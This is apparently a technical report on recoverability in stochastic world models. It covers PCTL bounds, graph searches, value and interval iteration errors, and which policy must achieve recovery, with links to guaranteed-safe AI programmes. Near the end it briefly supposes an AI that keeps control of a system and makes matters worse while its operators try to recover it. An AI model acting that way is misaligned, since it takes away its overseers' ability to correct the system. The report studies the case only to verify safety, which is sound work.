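# Probabilistic and Cost-Bounded Recoverability in Stochastic World Models

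## World models, safe sets and bounds on return

Recoverability is the ability of a system to return to an acceptable condition after leaving it. For example, a warehouse robot that can right itself after tipping over is recoverable with respect to tipping. Computer scientists and control engineers study recoverability using a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the state of the world. If the model includes chance, they must also ask how probable the return is and how much cost or time it takes.

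Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves statements about systems from mathematical descriptions of them. In this field, an engineer defines a safe set of states, and a safety property holds only if the system never leaves that set. A recoverability property allows the system to leave, as long as it can come back.

This allowance is hard to avoid in a stochastic system. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) point out in *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* that a stochastic system that runs forever will in general eventually break any bounded constraint on its state with probability 1. Their remedy is a recovery strategy that drives the system back. If a machine has a 1% chance of leaving its safe set at each step, the probability that it stays inside for 500 steps is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Its designer cannot guarantee that it will stay inside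 forever, but may still be able to put a bound on its return.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

In AI safety, such bounds belong to a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These approaches have three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system always complies, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. If neither is feasible, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at 9, and hold that strong guarantees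 need level 8 or above. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which is demanding. Recoverability fits this scheme because they use "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and not only in the strict sense of formal methods.

Dalrymple carried these ideas into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the machine-learning strand because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities it was meant to develop would arrive by default. The revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded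 AI* (May 2026), moves that strand's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and plans to focus on cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has had a call open since 4 September 2026 for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Probabilistic bounds remain part of the plan, since Ammann still wants specifications written as probabilistic temporal-logic claims. But proofs about software often involve no probabilities, so the programme's earliest demonstrations may make little use of them.

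### States, actions and policies

The standard stochastic world model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses the general form, which maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone. The probability of return has a definite value only once the policy is fixed, so every such number depends on a policy, even when the policy is not stated.

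Obtaining the world model is a separate problem. Engineers can write one by hand for a controlled setting, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse.

The safe set contains the states to which the system must return. An excursion is a single stay outside the safe set, ending in return or loss. A lost state is one from which no available policy returns the system to the safe set with positive probability. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without being reset, similarly defines an irreversible state as one from which no sequence of admissible actions leads back to where the agent started.

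Whether a state is lost depends on which actions are available. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a dropped glass, which someone with only glue cannot restore. Dai then adds a reset action, which represents a costly intervention by a human operator and leads from any state to the initial one. If the initial state is in the safe set, a model with this action has no lost states. An analyst who calls a state lost therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that no such intervention is available.

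Other authors use related terms differently. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state "irrecoverable" if a violation has not yet happened but no controller can prevent it, as when a car is going too fast on a slippery surface. The car might still be repairable after the crash, and so not lost in the sense above. Dai defines recoverability in terms of rewards, so an MDP is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Under this definition, an irreversible change such as mixing cream into coffee doesn't matter if it leaves that reward unchanged. In this report, recoverability always concerns return to a stated set of states.

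### A model with three states

A very small MDP is enough to work with. Its probabilities are invented for easy arithmetic and describe no particular machine.

| State | Action | Next: Safe | Next: Degraded | Next: Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | work | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Degraded | repair | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Degraded | restore | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Degraded | carry on | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
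| Lost | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The safe set has one member, Safe. Lost is absorbing, meaning the system never leaves it. Each step costs 1, so the cost of a return equals the number of steps it takes.

The system has three actions in Degraded. Repair is quick, but one attempt in a hundred wrecks the system. Restore is slow but harmless. Carrying on means working with the fault. It never leads back, and a system that always carries on ends in Lost with probability 1.

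Under a policy that always repairs, the system returns at the first attempt with probability 0.6, at the second with probability 0.39 × 0.6, at the third with probability 0.39² × 0.6, and so on. Its total probability of return is 0.6 / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.984. Under a policy that always restores, the probability of return is 1. A policy with memory can mix the two, for instance by repairing twice and then restoring until the system returns. Its probability of return is 0.6 + 0.39 × 0.6 + 0.39² ≈ 0.986, slightly higher than with repair alone, because it stops taking the one-in-a-hundred risk after the second attempt.

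### Why yes or no is too coarse

The simplest definition of recoverability classifies each state as recoverable or not, without assigning it a number. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts with a target set, finds the states that can reach it in one move, and then repeatedly adds states that can reach those through safe states. In the limit, this gives every state that has some path back to the target set, however long.

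This test works well if every action has a fixed outcome. When outcomes are random, neither of the two obvious ways to extend it is satisfactory. The first requires only that some path lead back with positive probability. Repair passes, but it would also pass if it had a 0.01 chance of reaching Safe and a 0.6 chance of reaching Lost, which no engineer would call recoverable. The second requires return with probability 1. Repair then fails because of its one-in-a-hundred chance of breakage, and it would still fail if that chance were one in a billion.

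Restore passes the strict test only because the toy model assigns it a risk of exactly zero, which real equipment rarely has. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed that any state could be reached from any other, which is false for most physical systems because they can break. Requiring certain return does not help either, since there is almost always some small chance of a sequence of events that destroys the machine.

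They propose a numerical safety level, δ. The helicopter flies under its exploration policy and is recalled at some moment. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the helicopter home with probability at least δ. This probability covers the whole trip, so it accounts for the chance that the helicopter crashes before the recall.

Stating a number lets people disagree about something definite. Starting from Degraded, repair meets a threshold of 0.95 but not one of 0.99. The mathematics does not determine which threshold is right. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have collective deliberation set the risk criteria, which seems sensible, though choosing the criteria would still be hard.

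### Writing the bounds in temporal logic

A verifier needs the requirement in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one candidate, and it is the usual choice for stating bounds on the probability that something happens over time. It has two kinds of formula. A state formula Φ is true or false in a state, and a path formula φ is true or false of a whole run of the system:

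Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P~p [φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U≤k Φ | Φ U Φ

Here *a* is a label such as "safe", ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, and p is a probability. X Φ means Φ holds at the next step. Φ U Ψ, "Φ until Ψ", holds on a run if Ψ holds at some point and Φ holds at every point before it. The version with ≤k also requires Ψ to hold within k steps. P~p [φ] turns a path formula φ into a state formula. It holds in a state if the total probability of the runs from that state that satisfy φ satisfies the bound ~p.

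"Eventually" is a special case of "until". F safe abbreviates "true U safe", and F≤k safe is its step-bounded version. "Always", written G, can be defined through F. A run stays safe forever exactly when it never reaches an unsafe state, so P≥p [G safe] can stand for P≤1−p [F ¬safe]. Ramponi and colleagues warn that the grammar does not allow "not" in front of a path formula, so G safe cannot be defined directly as "not eventually unsafe". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also defines the probability of avoiding a set as one minus the probability of reaching it.

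The grammar above cannot express costs. PRISM, a tool that checks such formulas automatically, adds an operator R for rewards, and the user can treat a cost as the reward. The formula R≤c [F safe] is then true when the mean total cost accumulated before the system first reaches the safe set is at most c.

| Formula | In words | In the three-state model |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.95 [F safe] | With probability at least 0.95, the system is in the safe set now or at some later step. | From Degraded: true under repair (0.984) and restore (1), false under carry on (0) |
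| P≥0.9 [F≤3 safe] | With probability at least 0.9, the system is in the safe set within three steps. | From Degraded: true under repair (0.925), false under restore (0.271) |
| P≥0.5 [G safe] | With probability at least 0.5, the system is in the safe set now and never leaves it. | From Safe: false under every policy (0) |
| P≥1 [G P≥0.95 [F safe]] | With probability 1, the system never enters a state from which its probability of return is below 0.95. | From Safe: true under restore, false under repair |
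| R≤15 [F safe] | The mean total cost until return is at most 15. | From Degraded: true under restore (10) |

Restore is a better choice than repair when there is no deadline, but a much worse one when the system must recover within three steps. The last row omits repair because about 1.6% of its runs never reach the safe set, and a mean over all runs would need a convention for counting them.

The fourth row nests one probability bound inside another, which recoverability often requires. "Eventually" includes the present moment, so P≥0.95 [F safe] is true in the state Safe even if there is no way back from Degraded. This problem is easy to miss because a tool may evaluate a formula only at the start. According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* manual page, the tool by default reports the value for the initial state, which in most models is safe. The nested formula avoids the problem by applying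 the inner bound to every state that the system goes on to visit.

A small change in wording can also change whether a requirement holds, even when both versions sound the same in English. An engineer might write "whenever the system is degraded, it returns with probability at least 0.95", or P≥1 [G (degraded → P≥0.95 [F safe])]. Under repair, this formula is true in the three-state model even though the system can end up in Lost, because Lost is not labelled "degraded" and the return requirement does not apply there. Replacing "degraded" with "not safe" makes the formula false.

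When the model is an MDP rather than a Markov chain, these formulas also don't specify which policy they refer to, or whether the inner and outer bounds must use the same policy.

Return also differs from safety in what an observer can learn from a single run. Ohlmann and colleagues describe the safety fragment of PCTL, which leaves out "until", as the formulas whose violation, but not satisfaction, can be observed in finite time. G safe fits this description because a single departure from the safe set refutes it. Arrival in the safe set confirms F safe, but no finite wait refutes it unless the system reaches a lost state. A system that has spent a thousand steps in Degraded may still return on the next one. With a deadline of k steps, the observer knows after k steps whether the system has returned in time.

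## Possible, certain or above a threshold

A recovery requirement can have three strengths. Positive-probability recovery holds in a state if, under some policy, the system reaches the safe set from that state with probability above 0. Threshold recovery holds if some policy makes this probability at least p, for a stated p between 0 and 1. Almost-sure recovery holds if some policy makes it 1.

Almost-sure recovery implies threshold recovery, which implies positive-probability recovery. Neither converse holds. For counterexamples, suppose that Degraded has only one available action at a time. The table adds a "poor repair", which leads to Safe with probability 0.01 and to Lost with probability 0.60, and otherwise leaves the system in Degraded.

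| Only action in Degraded | Probability of return | Positive probability | Threshold 0.95 | Almost sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry on | 0 | no | no | no |
| poor repair | 0.01/0.61 ≈ 0.016 | yes | no | no |
| repair | 0.60/0.61 ≈ 0.984 | yes | yes | no |
| restore | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

With the model's original three actions all available, Degraded has almost-sure recovery, because the system can always choose restore.

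### Searching the graph

Positive-probability and almost-sure recovery depend only on which transitions are possible, so an algorithm can decide them on a graph without arithmetic. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) gives the standard procedures. For positive-probability recovery, the procedure searches backward from the safe set, as in a model without chance, but adds a state to the set if at least one of its actions has a non-zero chance of leading there.

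In the three-state model, the search starts with Safe and adds Degraded, since both repair and restore can lead to Safe. It then stops, because Lost leads only to itself. The states left over are exactly the lost states.

Almost-sure recovery needs a search that also avoids dead ends. It keeps a set of candidate states and shrinks it:

1. Make every state a candidate.
2. Outside the safe set, discard every action that has any chance of leading out of the candidate set.
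3. Run the backward search using only the remaining actions.
4. Make the states it finds the new candidate set, and return to step 2 unless the set has stopped changing.

On the first pass every state is a candidate, so step 2 discards nothing, and the backward search finds Safe and Degraded. On the second pass Lost is no longer a candidate, so step 2 discards repair and carry on, both of which can lead to Lost. Restore remains and still leads to Safe, so Degraded remains a candidate and the procedure ends. If the model had no restore action, Degraded would have no actions left on the second pass and would stop being a candidate too.

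Neither search changes if restore succeeds once in a million attempts instead of once in ten. McIver and Morgan (2016), in *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs*, note that the actual probabilities are irrelevant to such questions in finite systems. The answers depend only on which probabilities are exactly 0, so a small modelling error can overturn a verdict of certainty.

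### Computing the probability

A threshold needs numbers. Let x(s) be the highest probability of return that any policy achieves from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equations, which express the value of each state through the values of its possible successors:

x(s) = 1 if s is safe

x(s) = 0 if s is lost

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) otherwise

In the three-state model, only x(Degraded) is unknown:

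x = max { 0.6 + 0.39x, 0.1 + 0.9x, 0.95x }

The three terms belong to repair, restore and carry on. The only solution is x = 1. Without restore it would be 0.984.

Without the line for lost states, the equations can give a wrong probability. The general equation for Lost reduces to x = x, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. Ramponi and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and prove that the true probability is the smallest non-negative solution. The backward search avoids the problem by identifying the lost states in advance.

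Forejt and colleagues also rely on the fact that there is always a memoryless policy that never randomises and achieves the highest probability of return, which keeps the computation manageable. An analyst who cares only about eventual return can therefore ignore more elaborate policies, such as repairing twice and then restoring.

Linear programming is one of several ways to solve the equations. It replaces the maximum with one inequality per action and finds the smallest x that satisfies them all. The inequalities are x ≥ 0.984 for repair, x ≥ 1 for restore and x ≥ 0 for carry on, so the answer is 1. This method can give exact answers but scales poorly to large models. Forejt and colleagues left it out of a comparison on models with between 166,016 and 1.87 million states for this reason.

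Policy iteration starts from an arbitrary policy and improves it. If it starts with "carry on", which has value 0, the best change is to "repair", which raises the value to 0.984. Restoring once and then repairing would achieve 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.984 ≈ 0.985, so the algorithm switches to "restore". The value becomes 1 and no further change helps.

Value iteration is the most common method, and PRISM uses it by default for MDPs. The method starts with x = 0 in every state outside the safe set, then repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand side of the equations. For Degraded, the first seven rounds give 0.6, 0.834, 0.925, 0.961, 0.975, 0.980 and 0.982. The value after n rounds is the highest probability of return within n steps, so the intermediate values can be used for deadlines. In the three-state model, repair is the better action with seven or fewer steps left and restore with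 eight or more, so a policy with a deadline may need to keep track of the time.

Ramponi and colleagues applied this kind of step-by-step calculation to a model of a fishery. They counted a fish stock as recovered once it reached 150 units of biomass, out of a maximum of 400, and required at least a 0.9 probability of recovery within five time steps. With a constant catch, no starting stock met this requirement. If the fishery reduced its catch in proportion to the shortage, starting stocks above about 65 met it. Stopping fishing completely lowered this figure only to about 45, and they suggested that the reduced catch might make more economic sense.

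### A threshold on every state amounts to certainty

Requiring that the probability of return be at least some threshold, such as 0.95, in every state the system can reach is no weaker than requiring certainty. An engineer who cannot guarantee return therefore cannot use this requirement as a weaker alternative.

Suppose that under the policy in force the probability of return is at least p in every reachable state, for some fixed p above 0. (If the policy has memory, a "state" here includes what the policy remembers.) Let u be the probability that the system never returns from one of these states. To stay out forever, it must first stay out for n steps. Call the probability of this o(n). It must then stay out forever from whatever state it has reached, and the probability of that is at most 1 − p. Therefore

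u ≤ o(n) · (1 − p).

As n grows, o(n) falls towards u, so in the limit u ≤ u · (1 − p). Since 1 − p is less than 1, u must be 0, so return is certain.

McIver and Morgan call this a zero-one law, and it holds even with infinitely many states. The law also explains why the search for almost-sure recovery is correct. In the final candidate set, every state has an action that cannot lead out of the set and may bring the system closer to safety. A policy that always takes such actions has a positive chance of return from each state in the set. Because the set is finite, the smallest of these chances can serve as p.

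The formula P≥1 [G P≥p [F safe]] therefore has the same meaning for every p above 0. Repair fails it both at p = 0.95 and at p equal to one in a million, because the probability of return from Lost is 0.

A threshold below 1 is therefore a distinct requirement only if some reachable state fails it. The earlier requirement about return "whenever the system is degraded" is distinct in this way because it excludes Lost. Repair meets that requirement with a threshold of 0.95 but not 0.99. An engineer who chooses a threshold below 1 should therefore specify where it applies, such as at the start of each excursion, and accept that the system may later reach states where it fails.

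The threshold at the start does limit how often this happens. Suppose the system returns with probability r from the start of an excursion. From any state where the probability of return is below q, the system stays out forever with probability above 1 − q. The chance of meeting such a state before returning is therefore at most (1 − r)/(1 − q). Under repair, with r = 0.984 and q = 0.5, this bound is about 3.3%, while the actual probability, that of reaching Lost, is 1.6%. Both figures are for a single excursion, and the risk accumulates if the system keeps leaving the safe set.

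*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) uses a related result, Lévy's zero-one law, which describes individual runs. Along almost every run, the probability of return given the history so far tends to either 1 or 0. If a system never returns to the safe set, that probability almost surely tends to 0, so it cannot stay at 95% forever.

The zero-one law requires a single p > 0 that bounds the chance of success from below in every state. A positive chance in each state is not enough. Suppose a machine wears out a little with each failed repair, so that attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1)². Every attempt could succeed, but the probability that all of them fail is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) includes a fixed lower bound in its version of the law to exclude infinite products like this one. A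 finite model in which the machine never wears out would not show this problem.

### From a chance within k steps to a mean time

The zero-one law does not specify how long return will take. To bound the time, the engineer needs an assumption that includes a deadline. Suppose that from every reachable state outside the safe set, the system returns within k steps with probability at least p. Then in each block of k steps, it fails to return with probability at most 1 − p, whatever happened before. The probability that it has still not returned after j blocks is at most (1 − p)^j.

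The mean return time is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the system is still out after n steps. This probability never rises, so the k terms belonging to each block are no larger than the probability of being out at the start of that block. Hence

mean return time ≤ k · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = k/p.

Restore returns within one step with probability 0.1, so the bound is 10 steps, which is also the exact mean. By the same argument, the system is still out after 66 steps of restore in fewer than one run in a thousand. Repair has no such bound, because the probability of ever returning from Lost is 0. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, prove the same geometric decline for systems with continuous states.

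*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) applies the block argument to models with unknown probabilities. If every state can reach the target in at most D steps, each with probability at least p_min, the mean time to reach it is at most D/(p_min)^D. This is useful when an engineer knows little more than the graph, but the bound can be loose. Suppose a machine returns to service after passing five checks in a row, each with probability 0.5, and starts the sequence again after any failure. The formula gives 5 × 2⁵ = 160 checks, but the true mean is 62.

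In a finite Markov chain, the mean return time is finite exactly when return is certain, a known result that *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) restates. The equivalence can fail with infinitely many states. A random walk that steps left or right with equal probability is certain to return to its starting point, but its mean return time is infinite.

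### Errors near the threshold

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, and programs usually stop it when the values change by less than some small ε in one round. Forejt and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that the result is within ε of the true answer.

In the three-state model with ε = 0.001, value iteration for Degraded stops after 14 rounds at 0.9915, although the true value is 1. A program using this value would wrongly reject a threshold of 0.995. The last change was only 0.00094, but the remaining error is nine times as large. Under restore the system leaves Degraded with probability only 0.1 per step, so each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. If recovery were slower, a change of the same size would leave a larger error.

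PRISM would avoid this mistake because, by default, it first runs the graph searches and sets certain returns to exactly 1. Those searches do not help when the true probability is just below 1. Suppose the only action in Degraded leads to Safe with probability 0.0009985 and to Lost with probability 0.0000015 per step, and otherwise leaves the system there. The true probability of return is 0.9985. PRISM's default test, a relative change below 10⁻⁶, would stop value iteration after about 6,900 rounds at roughly 0.9975. PRISM would then wrongly report that the system fails a threshold of 0.998.

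This error is a false alarm, but the same method can also approve a system that fails the requirement. The engineer might instead ask whether the probability of loss is at most 0.001 when it is actually 0.0015. If the program tests the absolute change against the same threshold of 10⁻⁶, it stops after about 400 rounds with an estimate of 0.0005 and approves the system. A relative test would avoid this error. Forejt and colleagues suggest that such a test may be more reliable for very small probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

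According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), model checkers had no reliable stopping rule even for this basic problem until a few years earlier. The solution, called interval iteration, was to compute a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop once the gap is smaller than the allowed error.

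With repair as the only action, the lower bounds for Degraded are 0, 0.6, 0.834, 0.925, 0.961 and so on, and the upper bounds start 1, 0.99, 0.986. A threshold of 0.99 is ruled out after two rounds, when the upper bound falls below it, and a threshold of 0.95 is confirmed after four, when the lower bound exceeds it. In the slow example, the lower bound takes about 7,600 rounds to pass 0.998, and until then the program can report that the question is still open.

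The upper sequence can get stuck if the system can wait. Adding an action that leaves Degraded unchanged would keep its upper value at 1 forever, because waiting preserves the state's current value. To prevent this, the algorithm must first merge any group of states in which the system could circulate forever into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out.

Interval iteration also cannot decide whether a threshold is met when it exactly equals the true value, because the bounds may converge to that value without reaching it. The graph search decides the case p = 1. Other thresholds require exact arithmetic, which PRISM offers for relatively small models.

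Nested formulas need extra care because an error in the inner probability can change which states count as satisfying the inner bound. Tkachev and Abate therefore compute two sets, one containing only states that certainly satisfy the inner formula and one containing every state that might. Evaluating the outer formula with each set gives a conservative answer and a permissive one. If the two agree, the approximation error has not affected the result.

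PRISM uses interval iteration only if the user turns it on. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents another method with guaranteed error bounds and finds it a reasonable alternative on a large set of benchmarks. Even a sound algorithm can give wrong results because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers at every step. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) deals with this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and gives a machine-checked proof that the algorithm is correct. It also reports that the model checker mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

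## Whose policy has to achieve the recovery

The Bellman equations for the probability of return take the maximum over actions, so they describe a controller that always makes the best choice. Replacing the maximum with a minimum describes a controller that always makes the worst choice. In the three-state model, the maximum probability of return from Degraded is 1, because the controller can choose restore, and the minimum is 0, because it can choose carry on instead. A controller that randomises between these two actions can produce any probability in between, so the claim that Degraded is recoverable is incomplete unless it specifies the policy.

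### Best, worst and actual behaviour

| Reading | Policy in Degraded | Probability of return |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | restore | 1 |
| Every policy (the worst one sets the number) | carry on | 0 |
| Task policy now running | for example, toss a coin between repair and carry on | 0.909 |
| Recovery policy run by someone else | repair, if that person has no other action | 0.984 |

The best-policy reading measures what recovery is possible in the world. Control theorists use it when they call a state irrecoverable, and the definition of a lost state also relies on it. If the best policy misses a threshold, so does every other policy that uses the same actions. But if it meets the threshold, recovery may still not happen in practice, because that policy may be unknown or no one may intend to run it.

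Under the every-policy reading, which is the usual convention for PCTL on an MDP, P≥0.95 [F safe] holds in a state only if all policies meet the bound. This reading suits a system whose behaviour its designers cannot predict, such as one that is still learning. But a single bad action is enough to make the property fail, and most realistic models contain one. The reading becomes more useful once the designer has blocked some actions. With *carry on* blocked, the minimum probability of recovery from Degraded rises from 0 to 0.984.

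An engineer can estimate the probability of recovery under the running policy by watching the system. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes an agent that records each state and action, waits up to K steps to see whether it returns to that state, and updates a running average with a 1 if it does and a 0 if it doesn't. If the agent's behaviour is stable, the average settles around the probability of return within K steps. This is a sound forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. However, it doesn't distinguish a change that the agent cannot undo from one that it could undo but never does, and the estimate can become outdated when the policy changes.

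### When the operators have different actions

Suppose an AI runs the three-state system and can restore or carry on, while its human operators can only repair. The AI can recover the system from Degraded with certainty, but the operators succeed with probability 0.984, so only the AI meets a threshold of 0.99. With a deadline of three steps, the operators are more likely to succeed than the AI because repair is faster.

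Separating the two policies also makes a threshold below 1 useful. When one policy governs the system throughout, a return probability of at least p in every reachable state amounts to certain return. This no longer follows when one policy determines which states the system reaches and another would bring it back. Under an AI that always restores, the system visits only Safe and Degraded, and the operators could return it from either state with probability at least 0.984. So the requirement "wherever the AI takes the system, the operators could bring it back with probability at least p" holds for p = 0.95 and fails for p = 0.99. The operators' own repairs might end in Lost, but the requirement covers only the states reached under the AI's policy. If the AI carries on instead, it eventually takes the system to Lost, and the requirement fails for every p above 0.

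An outsider can also be more capable than the agent. In the *REVERSAL-BENCH* experiments, some agents relied on recovery policies they had learned, while an outside mechanism reset others. As the environment became less reversible, every agent without resets ended up in an irreversible trap, while those with resets kept learning. The trap pulled harder than the agents' actuators could push, so no recovery policy of their own could have freed them.

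Dai points out that people who develop robots routinely provide such help, by replacing worn parts or clearing the workspace, but assumes the finished policy will have to work without it. A state that is recoverable in the laboratory can therefore be unrecoverable after deployment. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns to estimate whether its state is reversible, which helps it decide when to request intervention. The method needs labelled examples of reversible and irreversible states, and whoever labels them has to decide which actions count as available.

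### Recall at a random time

The δ-safety that Moldovan and Abbeel proposed for their helicopter already separates the policy that explores from the policy that returns. Their full definition also allows for uncertainty about the model. Let β be a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible MDPs. An exploration policy πₒ is δ-safe, relative to a home state s₀ and a recall time T, if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

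E over models drawn from β, and over runs of πₒ from s₀ up to time T, of Pr(πᵣ reaches s₀ from S_T) ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state at the moment of recall. A single return policy has to serve for every possible model and every state in which the recall may find the system. Moldovan and Abbeel let the recall come with the same probability, 1 − γ, at each step, though their method also works with a fixed time.

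In the three-state model, suppose Safe is home, the model is known, and γ = 0.99, so the recall comes after 99 steps on average. The task policy always works in Safe.

| Task policy in Degraded | Probability of getting home if the AI restores after recall | Probability of getting home if the operators repair after recall |
|---|---|---|
| restore | 1 | 0.999 |
| repair | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| carry on | 0.586 | 0.585 |

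Here the task policy matters far more than the return policy, because most losses happen before the recall. The averages also hide the operators' weaker performance from Degraded. In the first row, the operators satisfy δ = 0.99 because the system is already in Safe at about 92% of recalls, but their chance of recovery from Degraded is only 0.984. An engineer who worries about recalls made during a fault should therefore set a separate threshold for Degraded.

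Labelling certain states or actions unsafe and forbidding them does not work in general, because whether they are safe can depend on how often the policy uses them. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample with two policies that take the same first action and pass through the same state. One policy is safe at level 0.8, while the other is certain to end in a state with no exit. The same applies to the three-state model. If the AI carries on n times in Degraded and then restores, the probability of return is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.815 for n = 4 and 0.774 for n = 5. At level 0.8, forbidding carry on would be stricter than necessary, and permitting it without limit would allow the system to be lost.

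Recoverability should be judged by a single return policy across all possible models, because the agent doesn't know which model is correct. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example with two equally likely models to reject the weaker requirement that each model have some return policy. In one model, the way home from state B runs through U, and in the other it runs through L. If a wrong turn cannot be undone, an agent in B gets home with probability 0.5. Under the weaker requirement, the trip would count as perfectly safe, because the return policy could depend on information the agent doesn't have.

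The same issue arises in planning without probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) distinguishes a separate reverse policy for each original state from a "uniform" policy that works for all of them. For example, someone who knows what a file contained before it was overwritten can write the old contents back, but no single policy that sees only the new contents is sure to restore them. Similarly, operators who take over after an AI causes a failure may have every action the AI had and still recover less often, because they don't know what it did.

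### Planning a safe exploration

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for every case. They start from 3SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. They build an MDP in which the way home passes through one state for each clause, and the agent can leave a state only if a term in its clause is true. The belief gives every assignment the same weight, so the agent has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies all the clauses. The problem is hard because the model is uncertain. For a single known MDP, standard methods find the best return probability efficiently.

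Their solution replaces the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to compute. It uses the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home. The planning then has two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest lower bound v(s) from each state s. This is an ordinary MDP problem.
2. Find the exploration policy that gathers the most information while keeping the average of v at the moment of recall, less a further penalty, at or above δ.

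Linear programming solves both problems. Any policy that passes is δ-safe, but the method can also reject δ-safe ones. In one small grid world, a move left the return path open with probability 0.8, and the method overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover moved between squares 20 metres wide. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the measure of success was the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map.

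| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. At δ = 1 safe exploration was impossible. A constraint based on the average model alone, without the penalty, did as badly as no constraint. The results show that a safety constraint need not reduce exploration, at least on terrain with many traps. However, they come from one simulated landscape and measure what the rover learned rather than how often it would have returned from a recall.

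Dai objects that this approach requires detailed prior knowledge of the possible environments and is too conservative for an agent that is meant to learn. Dai prefers to allow resets and count them. Allowing resets is reasonable for a robot in a workshop with an operator nearby, but it would not have helped the rover.

### Who may help and who may obstruct

The cases so far assume that the AI either recovers the system or gives up control. It might instead keep control and make matters worse. PCTL cannot express this case because, as *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) points out, logics like it describe probabilities but not coalitions of players.

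Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*, supply the missing notation. Their model is a stochastic game, which is an MDP in which each state belongs to one of several players, who chooses the action there. Their logic, rPATL, adds a coalition operator to the probability bounds of PCTL. The formula

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [φ]

is true if the players in C have strategies that make φ hold with probability at least q, whatever all the other players do. (A strategy is the game theorist's word for a policy.) If C contains every player, this is the best-policy reading. If C is empty, it is the every-policy reading. PRISM-games, the extension of PRISM that checks such formulas, accepts both.

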